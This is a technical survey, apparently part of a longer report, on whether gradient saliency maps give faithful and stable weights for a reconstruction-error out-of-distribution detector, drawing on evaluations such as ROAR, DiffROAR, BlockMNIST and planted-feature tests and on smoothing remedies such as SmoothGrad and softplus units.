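Hooker and colleagues found that removing the pixels with the highest gradients did less damage than removing edges or random pixels. This result doesn't apply directly to a weighted reconstruction error, because they ranked pixels by the signed derivative, so a pixel with a large negative derivative counted as one of the least important. The 2021 detector of Cai and colleagues squares its weights, which removes the sign. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients before ranking, which is the relevant test for the detector, the gradients did only slightly better than random.

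SmoothGrad-Squared, in the last row of the table, gives much more encouraging results. It adds random noise to 15 copies of the image, squares the gradient of each copy and averages the squares. Averaging without squaring didn't help, and left accuracy on Birdsnap at 65.0%, almost as high as if nothing were missing. SmoothGrad-Squared would be easy to use in a detector, because the averaged square can replace $w_i^2$ in the formula for the weighted error. However, it needs 15 backward passes per input, while the plain gradient needs one.

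Part of this advantage may be an artefact. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful maps removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. A network can often guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, so a map that removes solid patches will do more damage even if it ranks the regions no better. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing one map was enough to bring its ROAR result on CIFAR-10 level with the best. Blurring a single squared gradient and running ROAR again would show how much of the gain comes from smoothness. Smooth weights might suit a detector anyway, because an unfamiliar stroke often causes reconstruction errors several pixels away.

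### What the model uses and what the data contain

ROAR trains a new network, which may rely on different features from the network that produced the map. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that uses only $x_1$ when $x_2$ carries the same information. A correct map marks $x_1$. But when ROAR removes $x_1$, the new network learns to use $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so the correct map looks worthless.

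Hooker and colleagues reply that when information is redundant, accuracy drops suddenly once the last copy is removed, so they test the removal of several different fractions of the pixels. Such a drop can show that the data are redundant, but not which copy the original model relied on.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration of ROAR on artificial data illustrates the gap. Each example has 16 features. Four contain a weak signal that determines the label, and all 16 contain a shared disturbance. They treat a ranking that puts the 12 features without signal first as the worst possible. As features were removed in that order, accuracy held up until those 12 were gone if the model was retrained, but fell quickly if it was not. They count the rapid fall against the deletion test.

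But the original model does use those 12 features. Take a smaller version with $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $z$ is the signal and $\eta$ the disturbance. The best prediction uses $x_1 - x_2 = z$. Although $x_2$ alone contains no information about the label, the model uses it to cancel the disturbance, so replacing it with its average makes the prediction worse. In the full example, least squares also gives the features without signal nonzero weights to cancel the disturbance. The deletion test's result was therefore largely correct for the original model, while ROAR's was correct for the data, since a new model can cancel the disturbance using only the four features with signal.

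If a detector is meant to protect a particular classifier, the saliency map should find the features that classifier uses. ROAR provides only indirect evidence of whether it does.

### Comparing the top-ranked pixels with the bottom-ranked ones

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, modified ROAR so that it compares the two ends of the ranking. They rank pixels by the absolute value of the gradient. One new network trains on images that keep only the top $k$ per cent of pixels, and another on images that keep only the bottom $k$ per cent. The score is the difference in test accuracy:

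$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the low-gradient pixels were the more informative ones.

Small fully connected networks had positive scores on house numbers (SVHN) but did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing. For the larger convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40. A detector that could weight only a fifth of the pixels would have kept more class information by choosing those with the smallest gradients.

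These are gradients of the logit, but Shah and colleagues repeated the tests on the convolutional networks with the gradient of the training loss and again found negative scores for $k$ below 30. The result also applies to the softmax gradient when the image is correctly classified, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax score and so the two gradients rank the pixels in the same order. Of the published doubts about saliency maps, this one applies most directly to the 2021 detector.

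After adversarial training, however, networks had positive scores on all four datasets. This method trains the network on images that an attack has slightly altered to raise the loss. With 10% of the pixels kept, these networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher on house numbers than ordinary networks did. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the pixels kept, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 each after adversarial training. An engineer could therefore get better gradients by using adversarial training, but the resulting networks are less accurate on unaltered images.

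DiffROAR has ROAR's main weakness, since it assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the old one. The arrangement of the remaining pixels may also affect the result, as it does with ROAR. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation, so they built a dataset in which they knew the right answer.

### A digit block and an empty block

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the class. The digit is in the top block in half of the images and in the bottom block in the rest.

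Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and their predictions almost never changed when Shah and colleagues blacked out the block without a digit. So the networks relied on the digit, but the networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks. The maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient highlighted the empty block because other images have a digit there, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the highlighting of the bottom block disappeared. They got the same results with other pairs of digits and with all ten. They also ruled out leftovers from the random initial weights as the cause, because the gradients after training were uncorrelated with those before it and at least ten times larger.

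Other kinds of map also leaked, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In some images, LRP highlighted only the empty block. This gives some reason to doubt the weights in the 2022 detector of Cai and colleagues, which come from LRP, although its camera images are very different from stacked digits.

### Why the gradient leaks

The simplest version of the explanation uses ten features instead of pixels. In every example, one of the first five features is 1 or −1 and equals the label, and the other nine are 0. The position of the nonzero feature varies, as the digit's position does in BlockMNIST.

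Write $R(t) = \max(0, t)$ for a ReLU unit and $s = x_1 + \dots + x_5$. Apart from a constant factor, the ordinary network that Shah and colleagues analyse computes

$$f(x) = R(1 + s) - R(1 - s)$$

and predicts the label 1 if $f$ is positive. Take the input with $x_1 = 1$ and every other feature 0. Then $s = 1$ and $f = 2 - 0 = 2$, which is correct. The network depends on the first five features only through their sum, so the derivative is the same for all five. It is zero for the last five. The gradient map has correctly discarded the features that never matter, but it can't show which of the remaining five matters in this example.

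A network with a different structure can show it:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left[R(3x_i - 1) - R(-3x_i - 1)\right]$$

For the same input, $g = R(2) = 2$. The units for $x_2$ to $x_5$ are off because their inputs are −1, so the derivative is 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for the others.

Suppose an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.35. The worst attack on this example changes the first five features to 0.65, −0.35, −0.35, −0.35 and −0.35. Their sum is −0.75, so $f = 0.25 - 1.75 = -1.5$ and the ordinary network is wrong. In the other network, the first feature contributes $3 \times 0.65 - 1 = 0.95$ and each of the others subtracts only $3 \times 0.35 - 1 = 0.05$, so $g = 0.75$ and the prediction is still right. The threshold in each unit blocks most of the small changes that add up in $s$, but it also makes the gradient zero for features that are close to 0 in this example.

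Shah and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units, a network of the first kind separates the two classes by the widest possible margin. Gradient descent approaches a widest-margin solution if it converges. Adversarial training is only conjectured to lead to the second kind. In their experiments, networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as both the proof and the conjecture predict.

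Whether the leak is an error is debatable. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_3$ is accurate, since raising $x_3$ would raise the score. But it misleads someone who wants to know which part of this image the prediction came from. Shah and colleagues grant that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but they have in mind using the gradient for that purpose.

A detector could even benefit from a less faithful map. Suppose $x_1 = 1$ as before, but $x_3$ is 0.3 where familiar inputs have 0, 1 or −1, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0. The ordinary network has a derivative of 1 at this input, so the weighted error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The other network's map is more faithful, but it gives $x_3$ no weight because $3 \times 0.3 - 1$ is negative, so the weighted error is zero and the detector misses the anomaly.

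Leakage also makes the weights more uniform. If the object can appear anywhere in the frame, a leaky map spreads its weight over the whole frame, which brings the weighted error closer to the unweighted one. This might be one reason gradient weights made so little difference in the 2021 experiments on house numbers and CIFAR-10, though nobody seems to have tested it.

### Planting a feature that the model must use

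Zhou and colleagues used ordinary photographs to build a test in which they knew what a network relied on. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the two labels at random, so that nothing in the pictures predicted the label. Then they altered every image with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue. A network that ignored the alteration would be right only about half the time, so one with over 95% accuracy must be relying on it.

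This avoids the problems of deletion and ROAR, because the network trains on the altered images and doesn't need to be retrained to test the map. It is also stricter than adding a feature that predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the class perfectly. They found that a network could do well using either the background or the animal, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been correct.

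They trained 100 networks, of which 70 passed 95% accuracy, and measured what share of each map's total absolute weight fell inside the altered region. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods, including the plain gradient, reached this consistently. SHAP, which estimates each feature's average effect when added to different combinations of the other features, did best. It put 69% of its weight in the region when the region covered 40% of the image. For most combinations of map and alteration, the share hardly rose as accuracy improved during training, although the network must have been relying more and more on the alteration.

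Maps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. A network can label an image negative because it has no watermark, and a map should then highlight where the watermark would be. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the original labels keep some of their meaning, so the network could rely partly on the bird. The plain gradient's weight on the watermark then stayed in the range they derived from theory, but only for images with a watermark. A detector has a similar difficulty when an OOD input is strange because something is missing.

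Their measure somewhat understates how useful saliency is to a detector that squares its weights. Suppose the altered region covers 10% of the pixels and each has a weight of 1, while every other pixel has a weight of 0.1. The region's share of the absolute weight is only 53%, because the small weights add up over so many pixels. Its share of the squared weight is 92%. A plain gradient with a mediocre score on this test could therefore still put most of a weighted error in the altered region, provided that its peaks are there.

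Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before relying on a saliency map, developers train a network that must use a known feature and check that the map highlights it. This is good advice for a detector, and the test takes little compute if the classifier is small. The known feature should resemble what the real classifier uses, since Chaszczewicz warns that results on data with a known answer don't necessarily carry over to real data.

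### When the tests disagree

Tests that measure faithfulness should roughly agree about which maps are good. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) checked this for three tests, using a CIFAR-10 classifier, four kinds of map and an edge detector. One test replaced the most important pixels first, so a better map made the softmax score fall faster. Another replaced the least important first, so a better map made the score fall more slowly. The third changed one pixel at a time and correlated the change in score with the pixel's importance in the map.

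The first two tests ranked the maps in nearly opposite orders. Gradient × input and SHAP did best when the most important pixels were replaced first. When the least important were replaced first, both did worse than a random order, and the edge detector was among the best, although it has no access to the classifier. Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of this to the images. An edge detector gives low ranks to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing such an area with the average colour destroys little information.

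Across images, the falls in score in the first two tests had a correlation of 0.28 for the plain gradient and 0.77 for SHAP. A large fall is good in one test and bad in the other, so a positive correlation means that a map that looks good on an image in one test tends to look bad on it in the other. This is probably because the score falls quickly on some images whichever pixels are removed first. To that extent, both tests measure how fragile the image is rather than how good the map is.

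The ranking of the maps also varied widely between images. On a scale where 1 means that the ranking is identical for every image and 0 means that agreement is no better than chance, the highest value was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. Without the edge detector, the highest value was 0.37. So even if a test reliably finds the map that is best on average over thousands of images, a different map may well be best for the next image. This matters for an out-of-distribution detector because it computes its weights for one input at a time.

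Tomsett and colleagues used one network and stress that their results show only what can happen, but later results are consistent with theirs. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that ROAR, deletion and insertion usually rank maps differently, and it describes a deliberately absurd map, Fake-CAM, that beats leading methods on existing tests. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) cites evidence that careless pixel removal distorts the rankings and that more realistic alterations help. A good deletion score is therefore weak evidence for any choice of weights. The BlockMNIST result is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on a ranking of maps and the right answer is known.

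### An impossibility theorem for other maps

Some kinds of map come with mathematical guarantees that the plain gradient lacks, and one might expect them to be safer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two of the most popular guarantees don't help with an important task. Let $\Phi_j$ be the importance that a method gives to feature $j$ at the input $x$, and let $X$ be drawn from a baseline, such as a single black image or the training data. A method is complete if

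$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the importance that feature would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The task is to infer how the output responds when feature $j$ moves within some distance of its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous and that the baseline includes values outside this range. It also assumes that the model class includes models that behave the same way near $x$ but in many different ways farther away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

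Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the feature importances can reliably tell two local behaviours apart, such as whether the model's output rises or falls. Someone who ignores the map and guesses "falls" with probability $q$ is right with probability $q$ for models whose output falls and $1 - q$ for models whose output rises, so the two probabilities add up to 1. No rule based on a complete and linear map can guarantee a higher total for all the models in question.

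An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the baseline be 0. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B climbs from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both have $f(1) - f(0) = 1$, so a complete method must give the feature an importance of 1 in both. Near the input, however, A has a slope of 1 and B has a slope of −2.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. In the example, the gradient is 1 for A and −2 for B, which is the information the task requires. Bilodeau and colleagues say that complete and linear methods are often less reliable here than the plain gradient. They also found failures on average, not just in the worst case, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

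However, the gradient can be unreliable for larger changes. In model B, extrapolating from the slope at $x = 1$ suggests that lowering $x$ to 0.2 would raise the output from 1 to 2.6, but the output actually falls to 0.8. Reconstruction errors can easily be as large as this change in $x$, especially on unfamiliar inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on inputs altered to suit the question at hand. For a weighted reconstruction error, an engineer could divide a digit image into 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, replace one patch at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and record how much the softmax score changes. This takes 49 forward passes, tests changes as large as the real reconstruction errors, and usually leaves the image looking more natural than a grey patch would. Even if the test is too slow for a detector in use, the engineer can check the gradient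 map against its results beforehand. It would miss features that matter only in combination across patches.

### Maps on unfamiliar inputs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from familiar images, although a detector depends on its map most when the input is unfamiliar. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) ran perhaps the closest test in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*. They compared how well methods that explain a prediction by selecting a small set of image regions perform on familiar datasets and on related unfamiliar ones. Insertion and deletion scores got worse by up to 40% on the unfamiliar images. In one example, the selected regions covered the distinctive parts of a familiar bird, but for a bird from another dataset they were fragmented and included irrelevant background.

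These methods are not gradient maps, and the drop is hard to interpret. Classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images, which by itself lowers the insertion score. If the full image has a softmax score of 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the curve otherwise has the same shape, the area under it is a third smaller even though the map is just as good. Dividing each curve by the score of the full image would remove this effect. Selecting the background could also be correct if the classifier based its prediction on it.

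Gupta and colleagues expect a model that predicts "cat" to highlight ears and whiskers even when the picture shows something else, such as a dog. But a faithful map should show whatever led to the prediction, however odd. These two aims conflict on out-of-distribution inputs, which are the ones a detector is meant to catch.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on BlockMNIST images with the digit always at the top. When they tested the networks with the digit at the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55%, barely above chance. If the gradient still favours the top block on these shifted images, a gradient-weighted reconstruction error will largely ignore the misplaced digit. But an autoencoder trained on the same data would probably reconstruct a digit at the top, where the input has only the pattern of lines, and that error would get a large weight. The detector might therefore still flag the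 image, because the top block has no digit.

No published test seems to measure how faithful the plain softmax gradient is on OOD inputs, but the planted-feature method could do this. An engineer would train a classifier on bird photographs in which only a watermark predicts the label, then add the watermark to a random half of a set of car photographs. If the classifier still separates marked from unmarked images with over 95% accuracy, it must still be using the watermark, and a faithful map should put its weight where the watermark is, or where it would be in an unmarked image. Comparing that region's share of the squared gradient on birds and on cars would show how much faithfulness the map loses under the shift. If accuracy collapses on the cars, the engineer no longer knows which region the map should highlight, and replacing patches one at a time is the better check.

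## When the map changes but the prediction does not

A weighted detector takes its weights from the gradient at a single input. Two nearly identical photographs can therefore get very different nonconformity scores if their gradients are very different, even when the classifier's output and the autoencoder's errors are almost the same for both. The gradients of ordinary image classifiers do change this much.

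### Kinks and ripples

The logits of a ReLU network are linear within each region of the input space, so a logit's gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the border, where a unit switches on or off. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the size of these jumps in place of the second derivative, which is zero inside each region. The output is continuous, so its value does not show when the input has crossed a border.

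Writing $R(t) = \max(0, t)$ for a ReLU unit as before, take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + R(x_1 - x_2)$$

which equals the larger of the two features. At $(0.51, 0.50)$ the output is 0.51 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.50, 0.51)$ the output is again 0.51, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Changing each feature by 0.01 has moved all the weight from one to the other. Normalisation doesn't help, because the weights already sum to 1 in both cases.

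A single feature is enough to reverse a slope. The function

$$g(x) = x - 2R(x - 0.50) + 4R(x - 0.51) - 2R(x - 0.52)$$

equals $x$ except for a small ripple between 0.50 and 0.52.

| $x$ | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.495 | 0.495 | 1 |
| 0.505 | 0.495 | −1 |
| 0.515 | 0.505 | 3 |
| 0.525 | 0.525 | 1 |

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.02, but the slope goes from 1 to −1 and then to 3. A detector that squares its weights is unaffected by the change of sign, but it weights an error nine times as heavily at 0.515 as at 0.505.

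The gradients of trained networks also fluctuate between similar images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved gradually from one photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looked the same to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to one pixel's three colour values fluctuated strongly.

### Random noise is enough

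Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how small pixel changes affect saliency maps, using 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels remained in the top 1,000. This held for the logit gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Changes designed to disturb the map altered it much more than random ones did.

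The overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 1,000 pixels from an image of 50,000 would share about 2% of their pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that random noise changed local patches of the maps without substantially changing their overall shape. In the same tests on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, the maps were more stable. This fits their explanation that many tiny changes can add up when an input has many features.

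In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives the average correlation between the maps before and after adding noise, for an ordinary network and one trained to have smoother gradients.

| Map | Ordinary network | Smoothed network |
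|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Of the five methods, the plain gradient is the least stable under faint noise. Guided Backpropagation is one of the most stable, but its map also hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights. A map that mostly follows the edges in an image will change little under faint noise, whether or not it is related to the prediction.

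### Curvature

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed, for six kinds of map, that barely visible changes to a photograph can make its map resemble the map of a different photograph. All the classifications stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001.

They trace this to the shape of the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. In the two-feature example, the inputs with an output of 0.51 form a right-angled corner. The inputs $(0.51, 0.50)$ and $(0.50, 0.51)$ lie on different sides of the corner, so their gradients are at right angles to each other.

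Their remedy is to round off the corners by replacing each ReLU unit with a softplus unit:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta t})$$

The slope of this function rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the rise more gradual. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $d(x, x')$ be the distance between two inputs measured along the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, as long as the gradient is not too close to zero,

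$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \le \beta\, C\, d(x, x')$$

where $C$ depends on the network's weights. A ReLU unit is the limit as $\beta$ grows without bound, so for ReLU networks this bound gives no protection.

With $\beta = 1$, the gradient in the two-feature example is about $(0.502, 0.498)$ at the first input and $(0.498, 0.502)$ at the second, so the jump has practically disappeared. Smoothing makes the gradient less precise elsewhere, however. At $(1.5, 0.5)$ the exact gradient is $(1, 0)$, and $x_2$ could double without affecting the output, but the softplus version gives $(0.73, 0.27)$.

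### Altered models with the same accuracy

Maps can also change when the network changes and the input doesn't. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered three ImageNet classifiers so that their maps changed. In some cases the map for an elephant highlighted a fire engine elsewhere in the picture. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, and the maps also changed for photographs the researchers had not used to alter the networks.

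Heo and colleagues tested whether one altered network had learned to use different pixels. They replaced pixels in the order given by the original map, and the predictions of the original and altered networks deteriorated almost identically, so both still relied on much the same pixels. Replacing pixels in the order given by the new map did less damage than replacing them in random order. Deletion tests have problems, but using the same pixel order on both networks removes some of them.

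Most of these results concern Grad-CAM and LRP, and the effect on gradients varied a lot between networks. But the cause applies to gradients in general. Training constrains a network's output on inputs like the training data, which leaves many of the output's derivatives unconstrained. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that if a function's values are fixed on the surface where the data lie, its derivatives perpendicular to that surface can take any value.

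Suppose $x_3$ is a border pixel that is black, coded as 0, in every familiar digit. Adding $10x_3$ to one class's logit doesn't change the predictions on those digits, but it adds 10 to one component of that logit's gradient. It also changes the softmax gradient, which would stay the same if the term were added to every logit. Ordinary training also leaves this part of the gradient partly to chance. In a fully connected network, a weight attached to a pixel that is always 0 gets no training signal, so it keeps its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it.

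This is a problem for an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector because unfamiliar inputs tend to differ from the training data in these directions. If an OOD image has a bright mark on the border, the gradient correctly describes how the classifier responds to the mark. But that response, and therefore the detector's weight for the mark, may come from random initialisation rather than training.

An engineer who fine-tunes a classifier and finds its accuracy unchanged can't assume that the saliency weights are unchanged, and should recompute the calibration scores. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) gives related evidence from classifiers that nobody had tampered with. Models that measured distances between data points differently could perform similarly, yet their explanations, which came from altering the input rather than from gradients, were not interchangeable.

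### Shifting the pixel values

The plain gradient does better when the network and its predictions stay the same and only the coding of the pixels changes. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tested this with the two digit classifiers mentioned earlier. They have the same connection strengths, and the first layer of the second one compensates for the shift in pixel values. If $m$ is the constant added to each input, a first-layer unit computes

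$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Every later calculation is therefore identical. The gradient passes the test because it depends on how the output responds to a change in the input, and adding a constant doesn't affect changes. Guided Backpropagation passes for a similar reason.

Gradient × input fails because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. In the earlier example with a logit difference of $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the input $(1, 1, 1)$ has a map of $(2, 0.5, 0)$. Subtracting 1 from every feature makes the input $(0, 0, 0)$ and the map zero everywhere, although the prediction is the same. A detector that normalises its weights would then divide by zero.

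Integrated gradients fail in the same way if the baseline is an image of zeros. They pass if the baseline is a black image, defined by the lowest pixel value, because black shifts along with the other pixels. But the black baseline fails when the shift is a picture, such as a checkerboard. SmoothGrad passes if the method whose maps it averages passes, and fails otherwise.

The test covers shifts but not changes of scale. If a feature's values are multiplied by 10, its derivative becomes ten times smaller and its reconstruction error ten times larger, so the product $w_i(x_i - \hat{x}_i)$ is unchanged. This no longer holds with normalised weights when features have different scales, as sensor readings often do, because the sum in the denominator changes by a different factor for each input. The engineer should therefore decide how to scale the features before choosing normalised weights.

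### Whether the map or the model is unstable

Ghorbani and colleagues say their results don't show that gradient maps are broken. The gradients at the original and noisy inputs are both correct, and they differ because the network responds differently at each input. On this view, a map that stayed the same would be wrong. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first splits on whether a feature is above 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features, so a correct explanation should change abruptly. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) also concludes that instability can be either a fault or a desirable property.

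*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) views stability more favourably, arguing that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones. That may hold when comparing serious candidates, but stability alone is easy to achieve. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared three gradient-based maps with constant maps that ignored the image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 reordered the pixels of the gradient-based maps almost arbitrarily but left the constant maps unchanged. The constant maps also better predicted how changes to the image would affect the output, though this is stronger evidence against the gradient-based maps in that task than for constant maps.

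The defence of the gradient holds for infinitesimal changes, but reconstruction errors can be large enough to make the slope misleading, as in model B in the previous section. In the two-feature example, if the autoencoder reconstructs $(0.51, 0.50)$ as $(0.11, 0.50)$, the slope implies that the output falls by 0.40, but it falls by only 0.01 because $x_2$ becomes the larger feature.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) compares the sensitivity of the map with that of the model. By this standard, a map that changes much more than the output does is undesirable. The decision tree needs a further check because its two branches could give the same output using different features. An engineer can replace patches of an image with their reconstructions, as in the previous section, and repeat this on a slightly noisy copy. If different patches matter in the two copies,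 the network uses different features. If the same patches matter and only the gradient differs, the gradient probably reflects fluctuations too small to matter for reconstruction errors.

Nobody has settled which is more common in large image classifiers. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might be central to the network's decision, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as open.

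### Smoothing the gradient or the model

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to $n$ copies of the input and averages their gradients:

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_j)$$

Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the results by eye, and a detector may need less noise than a readable picture does.

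To remove the ripples, a detector should average the signed gradients first and then square the result. Between 0.50 and 0.52, the slope of $g$ is −1 over one half of the range and 3 over the other. The average slope is 1, the same as without the ripple, but the average squared slope is 5, which is the square of the average plus the variance, $1 + 4$. SmoothGrad-Squared, which did well in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, squares before averaging and therefore gives extra weight to pixels whose derivatives fluctuate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, and that this is no longer true if one takes absolute values before averaging.

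Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, which *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies as a source of error in SmoothGrad's maps. The problem is severe for images of digits, because a black pixel coded as 0 becomes negative in half of the noisy copies. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) goes beyond averaging by using noisy copies to certify the stability of individual pixels in a map.

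Using softplus units only when computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent for a one-layer network with a suitable noise distribution, and the maps looked similar in deeper networks. Neither method changes the classifier's predictions, but the saliency weights describe a smoother function than the one the classifier computes. This is acceptable if the smoother function is a better guide to the effect of large errors.

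The alternative is to train a smoother classifier. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues combined weight decay, softplus units and a penalty on the second derivatives to get the correlations in the table above. Moderate weight decay improved accuracy as well as stability, and softplus units with $\beta$ of 5 or 10 barely reduced accuracy. Making any of the three too strong lowered accuracy.

Adversarial training also makes maps more stable, but it reduces accuracy more. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that it made plain gradient maps change less under noise on three image datasets. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adding a blurring filter inside the network made the maps more stable still, but lowered accuracy on the ImageNet subset to 66.6%.

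Adversarial training made stability slightly worse on a second measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as the maps fluctuating while the output stays the same. Part of the effect could be due to the smaller denominator, since adversarial training makes the logits change less. The absolute change in the weights probably matters more for a detector.

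The theoretical argument for smoother training uses a one-layer model, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$. Its gradient is $H'(w^\top x)\,w$, so noise can change the length of the map but not its pattern. Normalising the map would remove this instability without retraining. In deeper networks the pattern also changes, and the other remedies are needed because normalisation can't correct that.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost for each input | Cost in training or accuracy |
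|---|---|---|---|
| Average of signed gradients | Weights only | 10 to 50 backward passes | None |
| Softplus units for the map only | Weights only | One extra forward pass and one backward pass | None |
| Weight decay and softplus units in training | The classifier | One backward pass | Little at moderate settings |
| Penalty on second derivatives | The classifier | One backward pass | Extra backward passes in training; lower accuracy if strong |
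| Adversarial training | The classifier | One backward pass | Much longer training; accuracy fell by 10 to 26 points in Bhusal and colleagues' tests |

An engineer who can't retrain the classifier should first try using softplus units to compute the map, since this takes little work. Adversarial training is hard to justify for stability alone, but it also stopped the gradient from highlighting the empty block in BlockMNIST, which is a stronger reason to use it.

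### What unstable weights do to the score

Suppose the autoencoder's error in the two-feature example is 0.4 on $x_1$ and 0 on $x_2$ at both inputs. The plain squared error is then 0.16 at both. The weighted score is 0.16 at $(0.51, 0.50)$ and 0 at $(0.50, 0.51)$, although the two inputs are equally unusual and the prediction is the same. With softplus weights, both scores are about 0.040.

Without normalisation, saturation makes the score unstable even in a perfectly smooth network. If noise lowers the softmax score from 0.999 to 0.990, which few people would count as a change in the prediction, the weighted score becomes about a hundred times larger.

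Averaging the scores of ten reconstructions doesn't reduce either effect, because all ten use the same gradient. Calibration still controls false alarms, but the fluctuations make familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to separate. An adversary can also exploit them. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, note that detectors relying on saliency maps are less robust because the maps can be manipulated.

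Changes in the saliency map may harm detection less than the studies of maps suggest. The detector's score sums the weighted reconstruction errors of hundreds or thousands of pixels. If noise moves a large weight to a neighbouring pixel with a similar error, the map's top 1,000 pixels change but the score barely does. None of the studies above measured the effect on a weighted reconstruction error, so an engineer has to measure it for the detector in question.

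### A stability check

The check recomputes the score on slightly noisy copies of each input:

1. Choose some familiar inputs that were not used for training or calibration, and some OOD inputs.
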